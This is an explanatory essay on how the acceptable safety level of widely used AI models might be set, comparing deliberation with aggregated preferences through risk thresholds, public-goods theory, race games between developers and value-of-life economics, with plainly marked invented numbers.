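# Setting the safety level of widely used AI models by deliberation or by aggregated preferences

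## What a safety level is and who sets it now

The safety level of an AI model is the risk of harm that remains, and that somebody has accepted, once the model is in use with its safeguards running. A company that offers one model to hundreds of millions of people sets one level for all of them, and also for people who never use the model but can still lose their savings to a scam or a hospital appointment to a cyberattack. A society could make this choice in two broad ways, either by adding up people's existing preferences through prices, votes or polls, or by bringing people together to hear evidence and argue before they decide.

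AI companies now mostly choose the safety level of their own models. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, described his company's choice in an interview with Politico's newsletter Decoded in October 2026. He said the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology", according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI benefits warrant accepting some risks* (2026). He would refuse a bargain that promised no major hacks, no scams and no misuse. His reason is that he expects people to do "orders of magnitude more" good than bad with AI, according to NDTV's longer version of the story, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says AI Benefits Warrant Accepting Some Risks*. But he did not accept the gravest dangers, such as people seriously losing control of AI systems, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm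 from AI"*.

Altman was describing a rough level of risk for everyone. He would accept hacks and scams but not loss of control. Adam Carlson, a pollster quoted in Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026), complained that Altman had not specified which bad things he meant. That is a little unfair about the kinds of harm, since Altman named several, but right about the amounts, which he did not give. He refused a bargain with zero harm on one side, and that refusal is compatible with accepting almost any level above zero.

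The remark also drew an objection from Austin (2026), who points out in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make this trade. The objection applies just as well to a more cautious company, because a developer that withholds a model also decides for the people who would have gained from it. Altman makes a version of that argument when he rejects "a single lab in San Francisco" holding the technology and handing out its benefits. But when one lab decides to accept more harm, it also makes that decision for people outside the lab.

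### The parts of a safety level

"How safe should the model be?" bundles several choices together, and two people can agree on one of them while disagreeing on the rest.

Somebody has to decide which harms count. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a study of how other dangerous industries set limits on risk, shows how much this decision matters. If a developer counts only harm that occurs within twelve months of release, the period fits the business year but leaves out a biological weapon that takes several years to build. If it counts only direct effects, it includes the victim of an AI-assisted fraud but leaves out the worker who loses a job to an AI system. Geography matters too. The American nuclear industry considers people within one mile of a plant for one of its limits and the population within fifty miles for another, but there is no such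 radius for an AI model that people can reach from anywhere.

The level of risk combines likelihood and severity. The unit of measurement needs as much attention as the number. Aviation regulators count per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. For a chatbot, one might count per conversation. To use invented figures, a limit that sounds strict, such as one serious harm per ten million conversations, would allow a hundred serious harms a day from a model that held a billion conversations daily. Regulators also often treat one accident that kills a thousand people differently from a thousand accidents that kill one person each, so a single expected total may not capture what people care about.

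Choosing a safety level also means choosing how much usefulness, time and money to give up for it. A model that helps chemists develop medicines may also help someone develop a toxin, and a filter that blocks that person will also block some of the chemists. Further testing delays the release and takes money and staff. Many industries handle such trade-offs with two risk limits. In British nuclear regulation, as Koessler and colleagues report, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". For risks between such limits, the usual rule is that operators must keep reducing them until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Altman's sketch includes something like the upper limit, since he refuses to accept a serious loss of control, but nothing like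 the duty to keep reducing risks below that limit.

The last part is who bears the harm. The same yearly total of fraud losses looks different depending on whether it falls on people who enjoy using the model or on pensioners who have never used it. There is precedent for considering who is harmed as well as the total, since American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where the people at risk are in schools, hospitals or prisons. The affected people are harder to identify when a product has no fixed purpose. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites a technical standard whose list of affected groups for self-driving cars includes drivers, pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates. The paper notes that, for a general-purpose model, it can be unclear what the later effects will be or who will bear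 them.

### A question of fact and a question of value

People often argue at the same time about how risky a model is and how much risk is acceptable, though the two questions call for different kinds of evidence. In professional risk management, analysts estimate the risk before anyone compares that estimate with a criterion for what is acceptable.

Koessler and colleagues illustrate the difference with a company that, by releasing a model, might accept a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. Whether the increase is 0.01% or 1% is a factual question, which better tests, better intelligence about terrorists and better modelling would help to answer. Even if everyone agreed on 0.01%, one person might think the added risk acceptable in return for faster medical research while another thought it outrageous, and further tests of the model would not settle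 their dispute. Biologists and security analysts have special authority over the estimate, but their expertise does not obviously entitle them to a larger say than anyone else in whether to accept the risk.

Industries with decades of accident data still differ widely on how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. Across the industries and countries it covers, the acceptable yearly likelihood of such an accident ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, a factor of 100,000. Part of that spread surely reflects differences between activities, such as operating a tunnel and shipping chemicals. But one would expect the limits to be closer together if there were a correct figure that experts could look up.

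Estimating risk is harder to separate from making value judgements in practice than in theory. Estimates of AI risk are poor because there are few past incidents to learn from, the worst events are rare by nature, and the relevant knowledge is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, who know more about who might misuse them. Whoever acts on a poor estimate therefore has to decide whether to worry more about releasing a dangerous model or about holding back a harmless one. This is a value judgement, even when it is presented to the public as a technical margin of error.

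Many developers now measure marginal risk, the risk that a new model adds to a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use quite different baselines, including human performance, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. The choice of baseline affects how much total risk a limit allows. For example, if each model may add up to 5% to the risk of its predecessor, ten successive models at that limit raise the risk by 63% without any of them exceeding it.

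It also matters who estimates the risk. A limit fixed in advance stops a company from deciding, once the results are in, that whatever it found is tolerable. But as Koessler and colleagues concede, it also gives the company a stronger reason to produce a low estimate. A public body could decide with great care how much risk is tolerable and still have little effect if the developer controls the estimate of how much risk there is.

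### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm, beyond which the risk counts as unacceptable. A well-known example from American aviation is that the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Anyone can read this limit, understand what risk the regulator has accepted, and object to it.

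Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, more often use a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards or blocks release. For instance, a developer might rule that a model able to give usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon must not go on general release until specified protections are in place. Ability is a practical proxy for risk because a developer can test in a laboratory whether a model gives such instructions, while the chance that someone will act on them and succeed depends on much that happens outside the laboratory.

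The drawback of a capability threshold is that it doesn't show the public how much risk is being accepted. The danger from a given ability depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access to the model and how well prepared everyone else is, so the same threshold can mean a small risk one year and a large one the next. Ziosi and colleagues add that such thresholds mostly show whether a harm is possible but reveal little about how probable it is. They also say these thresholds suit some harms badly, such as violations of fundamental rights, which tests of a model's performance may not detect.

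In 2024, Koessler and colleagues proposed a compromise in which companies would first state how much risk is too much, then use that figure to help decide which capabilities should trigger action. Day to day, companies would rely mainly on capability tests. The researchers did not want the risk figure to settle decisions alone while risk estimates remained so unreliable. Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues said it was still an open problem how to define acceptance criteria for frontier AI that are meaningfully tied to harm.

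### Who answers the value question today

The safety level of an AI model is now set mainly by its developer, in a safety framework that the company writes itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company will tolerate, often because they set limits with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and give no measurable condition. The scores cover only published commitments, so a company might have a more precise figure in private, but outsiders would not be able to see it and dispute it.

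Stelling and colleagues observe that a developer without an explicit risk tolerance still defines acceptable risk implicitly, through the safeguards it decides to adopt. A company that stops adding protections and releases its model has judged the remaining risk acceptable, whether or not anyone there said so.

The law mostly leaves companies to set the safety level themselves. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and the European Union's AI Act requires the remaining risk in systems it classes as high-risk to be "acceptable" but gives no figure. In the United States, the companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and several are setting up a standards body. Austin considers neither the accord nor the standards body democratic. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds but regard regulators as "the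 most legitimate actors" to define them. Regulators would then need a way to find out how much risk the public is willing to accept.

### Aggregation and deliberation

Aggregation means combining people's existing preferences into one decision by a fixed rule. The rule might be a sum of what each person would pay for a safer model, a majority vote between two release policies, or a poll. Nobody has to explain why they want fewer refusals or more caution, and a hasty view counts as much as a considered one.

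Deliberation is a structured exchange of information and reasons before a decision, in which participants may change their minds. For example, a person might at first want the model to refuse as few requests as possible, but want something else after hearing from a fraud victim and a doctor who relies on the model. Deliberation is meant to elicit this later view.

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social and political theorist, gave the contrast its classic form in his essay "The Market and the Forum" (1986). He used "the market" for a view of politics he found in social choice theory, the formal study of rules for combining individual preferences. In this view, preferences are given and the decisive political act is voting in private, much as a shopper picks a product. He used "the forum" for the opposing view, taken largely from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that the aim of politics is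 to change preferences through public and rational discussion.

Elster's main objection to the market picture was that it judges citizens' choices by a standard that suits only shoppers. We let shoppers have what they want without asking for reasons insofar as their purchases affect only themselves, but citizens' choices also affect other people. The level of risk in a widely used model is a citizen's choice, because anyone who asks for looser safeguards is asking on behalf of everyone a misused model could hurt. Elster also doubted that stated wants should be taken at face value, because people tend to stop wanting what they believe they cannot have. A person who thinks AI-assisted fraud is inevitable may say they are content with a level of risk that they would reject if they thought it could be lower.

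But he also saw problems with the forum. Discussion takes time, may produce conformity rather than conviction, and may not end in agreement. He thought its purpose was to reach a decision, and he resisted the idea, which he associated with Hannah Arendt among others, that taking part in politics is valuable mainly for its own sake.

Most real procedures combine deliberation with aggregation, because decisions have deadlines and people go on disagreeing. A citizens' assembly, a body of people chosen by lot to resemble the population, typically learns and argues for several days and then votes on its recommendations. Elections also end in a vote, after months of public argument, much of it unstructured. Existing risk regulation has drawn on both approaches. Koessler and colleagues mention British regulators who inferred existing preferences from the risks people already accept in activities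 such as driving, and American nuclear regulators who consulted the public on their safety goals. A consultation collects people's reasons but does not usually require them to respond to one another.

It is hard to set a safety level without combining deliberation and aggregation. The possible levels form a scale, and a developer can run its model at only one point on it. Even after an excellent discussion, some participants will want a stricter level than others, so they will need a counting rule, perhaps a majority vote or an average, to choose one.

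## Why one safety level has to serve everyone

People need a rule for aggregating their preferences only when they can't each have what they want. Diners who disagree about food can order different dishes, so they don't need to vote. Anyone who wants one safety level for a whole society therefore has to explain why users can't each choose their own. The usual explanation comes from the economics of public goods, and it fits some parts of AI safety much better than others.

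### What makes a good public

Economists call something a public good if one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others (non-rivalry) and nobody can shut particular people out of it (non-excludability). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Paul Samuelson built his definition on non-rivalry in 1954, and Richard Musgrave added excludability in 1959. National defence has both properties, and a grain of rice has neither. Some goods have only one. It is hard to stop people from fishing in the open sea, but each catch leaves fewer fish for others. A half-empty cinema can seat another viewer without taking anything from the rest, but it can turn away anyone without a ticket.

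Citizens may want very different amounts of defence, but they all live with the amount their country has, because no one can opt out or buy extra. People who disagree about a public good therefore have to share a common choice.

Technology can move a good from one category to another. Radio broadcasts were open to anyone with a receiver until digital equipment let broadcasters block people who had not paid. The same could happen to some AI safeguards, so it is better to check which category each one belongs to than to infer it from the label "safety".

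### Which parts of AI safety pass the test

| Part of AI safety | Does one person's benefit leave less for others? | Can the supplier shut people out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting third parties from AI-assisted cyberattacks | No | No | Public |
| Protecting people from weapons made with AI help | No | No | Public |
| Protecting people from loss of control over AI systems | No | No | Public |
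| Knowledge of how to make models safer | No | Only while it stays secret or under patent | Public once it spreads |
| Safety researchers and computing power | Yes | Yes | Private |
| Content filters and age settings | Each account has its own | Yes | Largely private |

Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse to help anyone break into a hospital's computers. Protecting one patient doesn't reduce the protection of others, and the developer can't withhold it from people who don't subscribe. A patient also can't get more of it by paying for the most cautious chatbot, because the attacker will use a different one. Protection from weapons misuse and from loss of control works the same way on a larger scale, since a pathogen could also infect people who had chosen a careful model.

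People and institutions can still buy some protection of their own. A hospital can strengthen its network, and a rich country can stockpile vaccines. These measures limit the damage an attack does to the buyer, but they do little to change the chance that a model helps someone attempt one.

By contrast, each household can decide whether to use a filter that keeps violence out of a child's bedtime stories, because its neighbours don't have to live with that choice. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, allows for this kind of variety. He proposes that a council of citizens approve three "constitutions", the documents that set out a model's values, and that developers remain free to offer models trained to other standards.

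One way to sort the harder cases is to ask who would be hurt if one user picked the loosest setting. The setting is private if the harm would fall mainly on that user, but it belongs to the shared safety level if the harm would fall on strangers, even where the developer can vary it by account. For example, a developer might check a chemist's identity and then loosen the filter on toxins for her. If a thief took over her account, strangers would bear the risk, so a society also has to decide how easily people can get such access.

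The argument for a collective decision covers only protecting third parties. A government might also want to regulate age settings because some parents will never adjust them. That may be a good reason, but it rests on protecting children and gets no support from the theory of public goods.

### How much of a public good to provide

A buyer of an ordinary good compares its price with her willingness to pay, the most she would give up to get it. A public good reaches everyone at once, so its cost has to be compared with the sum of everyone's willingness to pay. Under the condition Samuelson set out in 1954 (Pickhardt, 2009, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*), the level of the good should keep rising as long as the sum of everyone's marginal value (what one more step is worth to them) exceeds the marginal cost (what that step costs). The values are added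 across people but the cost is counted only once because, as the textbook chapter Macmillan's *17.4 Public Goods* explains, people consume the good jointly, while its production costs work like those of any other good.

If the sum of what the step is worth to each person exceeds its cost, a government could charge each person slightly less than that worth, cover the cost and leave everyone better off, so the lower level cannot be the best one available. If the sum is less than the cost, skipping the step saves enough to compensate everyone who wanted it, with money left over.

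The formal version, which *Samuelsons rule for public goods* (2017) sets out for two people, makes one person as well off as possible while holding the other at a fixed level of well-being. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be their private consumption, $G$ the public good, $U^1$ and $U^2$ their well-being, and $F(x_1+x_2, G) \le 0$ the limit on what the economy can produce. With subscripts for the effect of a small increase, and $\mu$ and $\lambda$ for the weights on the two constraints, the best outcome satisfies

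$$U^1_x = \lambda F_x, \qquad \mu U^2_x = \lambda F_x, \qquad U^1_G + \mu U^2_G = \lambda F_G.$$

Dividing the last equation by $\lambda F_x$, and using the other two to replace that term for each person, gives

$$\frac{U^1_G}{U^1_x} + \frac{U^2_G}{U^2_x} = \frac{F_G}{F_x}.$$

Each fraction on the left is the amount of private consumption one person would give up for a little more of the public good. The fraction on the right is the amount society has to give up to produce it. Each additional person adds a term to the left side.

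Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, states the condition only for taxes that do not distort people's behaviour. If the tax that pays for safety also discourages useful work, a safety step costs society more than the amount budgeted for it.

### An example with five groups

In this example with invented numbers, five groups of equal size, A to E, are all affected by one AI model, whose safety level can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Higher levels leave less risk. The table shows the most each group would pay for each step up. Each step costs 20, which stands for the usefulness, time and money people give up. The groups share the cost equally, so each pays 4 per step.

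| Group | Step from 0 to 1 | Step from 1 to 2 | Step from 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| E | 18 | 16 | 9 |
| **All groups** | **43** | **31** | **17** |
| **Cost of the step** | **20** | **20** | **20** |

If each group had to buy safety on its own, the level would stay at 0, because each step costs 20 and even E, which cares most, would pay only 18 for the first. Together, the five groups value the first step at 43, the second at 31 and the last at 17. The efficient level is therefore 2, which is worth 74 to the groups and costs 40.

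D and E could in principle reach level 2 without the others, since together they value the first step at 30 and the second at 25. But each would rather let the other pay. If they split the cost of the first step, at 10 each, D comes out 2 ahead and E 8 ahead. If D backs out and E pays the full 20, D gains 12 and E loses 2. If E backs out instead, E gains 18 and D loses 8. Each group does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays and both gain nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone's best individual choice leads to a result that everyone likes less than cooperation. The problem gets worse when each group consists of millions of people, who can also leave the bill to other members of their own group.

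Real people free-ride less than this reasoning predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard experiment in which, say, ten students each receive €10 and choose how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If everyone gives everything, each student leaves with €20, but a student who keeps her own money while the rest give theirs leaves with €28. Purely selfish players would give nothing, but groups usually contribute between 40% and 60% of the best possible total, and more if they can talk face to face. Contributions fall as the game goes on but do not reach zero. Voluntary payment might therefore produce some safety in the example, but probably less than level 2.

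The efficient level does not suit everyone. At level 2 each group has paid 8, but A has received only 3 in value, so it is 5 worse off than at level 0. B is 1 worse off, while C gains 1, D gains 13 and E gains 26. The winners could compensate A and B and still be 34 ahead, but Samuelson's condition does not require them to. Without compensation, the case for level 2 depends on judging that the larger gains justify the losses, which is a question of fairness as well as efficiency.

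The economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe objected that going from "worth it in total" to "everyone must pay" justifies force against anyone whose contribution would benefit others. His objection has some merit when the government wants to build a lighthouse, because people who refuse to pay for one leave their neighbours no worse off than before. It is weaker when a model adds a new danger, because leaving the level at 0 also imposes something on people, by making D and E live with a risk they never agreed to.

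### When several developers share the work

The example has only one supplier, but several companies offer capable models, and the public's protection depends on how their efforts combine. Economists had usually assumed that contributions to a public good add up, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules apply in important cases. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor supplies, or $X = \min(x_1, \ldots, x_n)$. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the difference with the defence of a city. If attackers can choose where to climb the wall, the city's safety depends on the wall's lowest point, and extra bricks elsewhere are wasted.

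Protection from misuse often follows the weakest-link rule, meaning that the least safe model sets the level of protection for everyone. Suppose three developers have equally capable models, two at safety level 3 and one at level 1. A criminal refused by the two careful developers will turn to the third, so the public gets level 1 protection. If one of the careful developers spends heavily on better safeguards, the public still gets level 1. But if it drops its safeguards altogether, everyone falls to level 0.

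Varian shows that in this case, the party with the least to gain from reliability, relative to its costs, sets the level for everyone. If parties differ in their costs, adding more of them makes the system less reliable, because the newcomers may include one with even higher costs. Wioletta Dziuda, of the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, describes a model in which adding firms also makes the race to advanced AI riskier, because each firm has more reason to cut corners to get there first.

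Hirshleifer's more hopeful finding was that voluntary effort comes closer to the ideal under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up. A contributor who does less lowers the amount that everyone receives, including their own, so no one can rely on others to make up the difference. In Varian's version, identical parties choose the best possible level without outside pressure. But in these models, only the contributors benefit. AI developers bear only part of the harm from an attack on a hospital, so identical companies could all choose the same safety level and still leave it far too low for the patients.

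The real situation is also less extreme than a pure weakest link. The careless developer's model may be too weak to help with a serious attack, or a criminal may not know how to get it. In a correction to his paper, Hirshleifer (1985) discussed intermediate cases in which the smallest contribution counts most but larger ones still count. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public so that anyone can run or alter them, bring the situation closer to a pure weakest link. Their developers cannot recall them, so a capable one with poor safeguards can limit the long-term protection that other companies' filters provide.

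Safety research, by contrast, resembles the best-shot case. If one company discovers and publishes a reliable way to detect dangerous behaviour, every other developer can use it. A single firm may therefore do more for the public by sharing a discovery than by holding back its own model.

For the weakest-link case, Varian recommends a legal standard of care. A party that meets the standard owes nothing if the system fails, while one that falls short pays for the losses it causes to others. He also notes that the standard gives everyone an obvious level to aim for when several outcomes could be stable. Applied to AI, this would mean that society has to set one level for all developers whose models could cause the same harm. Asking each company's users what level they would like would not make the least safe developer any safer.

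### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

Developers may not keep to a common standard voluntarily. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly expressed support. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, observe that the race goes on anyway, because companies are competing with each other inside a larger contest between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the fear that China will win as their main argument against binding rules.

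Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that both races are like a stag hunt, not a simple prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt is a game named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can leave and be certain of catching a hare, which is a poorer meal. They all prefer the stag, and a hunter goes after a hare only if he expects the others to leave. Here the stag is AI development slow enough to be safe, and the hare is the temporary lead that one company or country can gain by continuing to race.

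The games differ because a player that was certain its rival would hold back would race in a prisoner's dilemma but hold back too in a stag hunt. Another set of invented numbers shows how the same race can be either game. Two developers each get 10 if both hold back. If nothing goes wrong, a developer gets 14 by racing alone, 5 if both race, and 2 if it holds back while its rival races. But if either races, there is some chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

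| One developer's expected result | 10% chance of disaster | 40% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| It races alone | 12.6 | 8.4 |
| Both race | 4.5 | 3 |
| It holds back while its rival races | 1.8 | 1.2 |

With a 10% chance of disaster, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. With a 40% chance, each side does best by matching its rival, whether the rival races or holds back, so it is a stag hunt. The switch comes at about 29%. Landemore and Tang's claim therefore depends partly on how dangerous racing is, and even more on how dangerous the racers believe it is. If one government puts the chance at 40% and its rival puts it at 10%, the first is effectively in a stag hunt while the second is in a prisoner's dilemma.

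Other researchers disagree about which game fits. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes the prisoner's dilemma reading to people who favour racing towards artificial general intelligence. It disputes their view that racing is in a country's own interest, partly on the grounds that racing makes rivals more likely to race. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development is the tempting choice in every round. If nothing went wrong, two players who were always unsafe would earn 68 points for every 59 earned by two safe players. Once the maximum risk of losing those earnings passes about 13%, two safe players do better overall, but the temptation in each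 round remains. Both sides can therefore have a reason to want restraint when the risk is serious, yet still not have enough reason to practise it.

A company's public support for a slowdown doesn't show whether it is in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. It would welcome a general slowdown in a stag hunt because it wants to join one, and in a prisoner's dilemma because it would like its rivals to slow down. What the company does once it knows the others have stopped would distinguish the two, but that is hard to observe while everyone is still racing.

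Landemore and Tang argue that a stag hunt calls for a different remedy, assurance, by which they mean a way to check that others are holding back and a witness whom every side believes. The outside evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could provide some of the checking. But Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators who work for the companies and judge models against the companies' own limits could reassure a rival. They propose a citizens' assembly as part of the answer.

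Research on weakest-link games, which, like a stag hunt, have both good and bad stable outcomes, gives some support to the idea that seeing what others do helps. Varian finds that if one party moves after seeing the other's effort, only the best of these outcomes remains. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) reports that participants who moved in turn behaved much as the theory predicts, while those who moved at the same time did so only partly. In the laboratory, though, a player can see exactly what the other has contributed, whereas a government may have to guess what is happening in a secret data centre.

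Assurance that a rival will hold back may also need to be very strong. In the 40% column above, a developer should hold back if it is at least 53% confident that its rival will. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. If officials rate being left behind at −20 instead of 1.2, the game is still a stag hunt, but they need about 93% confidence before holding back makes sense.

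In a prisoner's dilemma, even perfect information doesn't prevent racing, because a player that knows its rival has stopped will race ahead. Some authority has to penalize racing. In the 10% column, a penalty of more than 2.6 would make restraint the best response to restraint. A penalty that large turns the dilemma into something like a stag hunt, in which the players still need to know that others are complying. So inspection is necessary whether the situation is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The disagreement is about whether penalties must come with it. Relying on assurance alone seems a gamble, since nobody knows how each government judges the risk.

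The leading company might also slow down for its own reasons. In the formal model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the leader races past the point that safety research can support, then pauses until either the research or its rival catches up. The company behind always races. This is more encouraging than a race without pauses, but the leader decides how far to go past that point, and people outside the two companies have no say.

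### AI safety as a global public good

Because AI risks cross borders, some governments and researchers have called AI safety a global public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether that label fits. Its sixteen authors include researchers from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Chinese universities and organisations, and they say that not all of them agree with every point.

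The paper concludes that the "public good" label is useful but incomplete. The label explains why markets are likely to provide too little safety, since a company pays the full cost of its precautions and captures only some of the benefit. It also supports public investment and international coordination. But the paper finds no single good in AI equivalent to clean air in environmental policy. Safe systems, scientific knowledge and the capacity to govern AI all have some features of public goods, while the tools that produce them may be rival or excludable. The paper also suggests that global rules could grow out of national ones, as happened in nuclear, aviation and food safety. It ends with a research agenda and recommends no specific policy.

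One of their reservations is that when everybody shares a responsibility, nobody in particular can be held to it. A few companies and states build the most dangerous systems, and the label might let them present their own obligations as a task for all humanity. The weakest-link argument supports this reservation, because the public needs to know which developer is falling short.

Blomquist and colleagues also worry that safety and capability are hard to separate. Better tools for understanding a model's inner workings can help people supervise it, but also build a more powerful one. A state may therefore refuse to share safety research with a rival, even though sharing would make both safer. Finally, they worry about fairness between countries. Poorer countries bear risks from models they did not build, but strict requirements could also slow their access to the benefits, and powerful states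 may write the rules. Of the five groups, a country might resemble group A because it has more urgent uses for its money, even if its people would suffer badly from an accident.

### What the reasoning leaves open

The theory of public goods shows that somebody has to decide for everyone how much third-party protection there will be. If nobody does, the least careful developer with a capable model sets the level. The theory also gives a definite answer, level 2, once the values in the table are known, but no government has such a table. People who expect to pay according to the values they report have a reason to understate them. Economists have devised procedures that reward honesty, but these have drawbacks of their own.

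Even honest answers might be poor guides. Group A may value safety at 2 because it has weighed the risk carefully, or because nobody has told its members how an attack on a hospital would affect them. Under Samuelson's condition, the 2 counts the same either way. Applying the condition also requires knowing whose values to include in the sum, which isn't obvious when a model released in one country can cause harm in another.

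The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson distinguishes two ways people can exercise their freedom over a good: exit, which means leaving a market good and buying something else, and voice, which means speaking up about a political good. Nobody can exit from the risk that a stranger will misuse an AI model, so people who dislike the safety level can change it only through voice. They could do this through a survey of what they would pay, a ballot or an assembly, and these methods may produce different levels even with the same five groups.

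## Adding up what people would pay for safety

To fill in a table like the one for groups A to E, a government would have to find out how much people would pay for a lower risk. It could then add up their answers and compare the total with the cost. Regulators of pollution and road safety do this routinely, and economists have begun to apply the same reasoning to AI. Most of the difficulty is in finding out how much people would pay.

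### Putting a price on a small risk

Economists estimate these values in two main ways, and a white paper by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2017) draws on both. In a stated-preference survey, researchers ask people what they would pay. In a hedonic wage study, they compare pay in more and less dangerous jobs. For instance, if workers want an extra $500 a year to accept an additional 1-in-20,000 yearly chance of being killed, they are trading money against risk at $10 million per death.

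Economists call this rate the value of a statistical life. The EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains it with 100,000 people who would each pay an average of $100 to reduce their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die, and together they would pay $10 million for that:

$$\text{value of a statistical life} = \frac{\text{willingness to pay}}{\text{reduction in risk}} = \frac{100}{1/100{,}000} = 10{,}000{,}000 \text{ dollars}.$$

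Suppose a new safeguard on an AI model made cyberattacks on hospitals rarer, and so cut everyone's yearly risk of death by one in a million in a country of 300 million people. It would save about 300 lives a year. Valuing each life at $10 million makes the safeguard worth $3 billion a year, or $10 per person. By this method, the developer should adopt it if its total cost, including the value of the useful answers it blocks, is less than $3 billion a year.

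The $10 million is not what anyone would pay to escape certain death, and most people don't have that much. The term "value of a statistical life" has caused so much confusion that the EPA's science advisers supported dropping it and suggested "value of risk reduction" instead (EPA, 2022).

According to EPA (2024), the figure would ideally come from a study of the people a policy affects and the type of risk it reduces. Analysts rarely have the time or money for a new study, so they borrow figures from old ones. Wages show how much extra pay people want for dangerous work only because workers can choose a safer job, so wage data would be little help with AI misuse, a risk nobody can opt out of. Analysts would have to run a survey or borrow a figure from a quite different risk.

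Such figures are disputed even for ordinary products. In February 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew guidance on the value of a statistical life that it had issued less than two years earlier. Its reasons included flaws in the evidence and a concern that it appeared to be inflating benefits to support regulations it wanted.

### Risks that everyone shares

The method works best for small risks that affect people separately. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2017) describes the typical environmental policy as making a marginal change in a relatively small risk, and analysts add up these changes over the population. The hospital safeguard fits that description, but the worst dangers from AI do not.

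One difficulty is that the rate people would pay to avoid small risks is a poor guide to what they would pay to avoid large ones. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's output per person in the United States, about $85,000, but people could pay it over many years. For a 50% risk, the same multiplication gives $5 million each, which most people could not pay in a lifetime, so willingness to pay has to level off as the risk grows.

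The other difficulty is that people may all die together. Suppose the safeguard instead removed a one-in-a-million yearly chance that everyone in the country would die at once. It would reduce each person's risk by the same amount as before and still prevent an average of 300 deaths a year, so the method would again value it at $3 billion. But many people would think it worth far more than the first safeguard. When 300 people die, others can bring up their children and continue their work, but nobody would be left to do that if everyone in the country died.

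In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones concedes that his model treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of human extinction, and that many people would instinctively be more cautious about extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, offer an evolutionary reason for this caution. A population can make up for individual deaths by having children, but it cannot recover if everyone dies.

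### How much extinction risk the models accept

Jones's 2023 paper asks how long a society should run a powerful AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. In the simplest version, consumption grows by 10% a year while the AI runs, and each year brings a 1% chance of extinction. Jones says his risk figures are "completely made up" and serve only to show the trade-off. Running the AI for longer is worthwhile as long as

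$$\delta \, v(c) < g,$$

where $g$ is the growth rate, $\delta$ is the yearly risk of extinction, and $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Starting from a statistical life worth about $10 million, Jones values a year of life in the United States at around $250,000, or six times yearly consumption. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, society should therefore keep going until $v$ has risen from 6 to 10.

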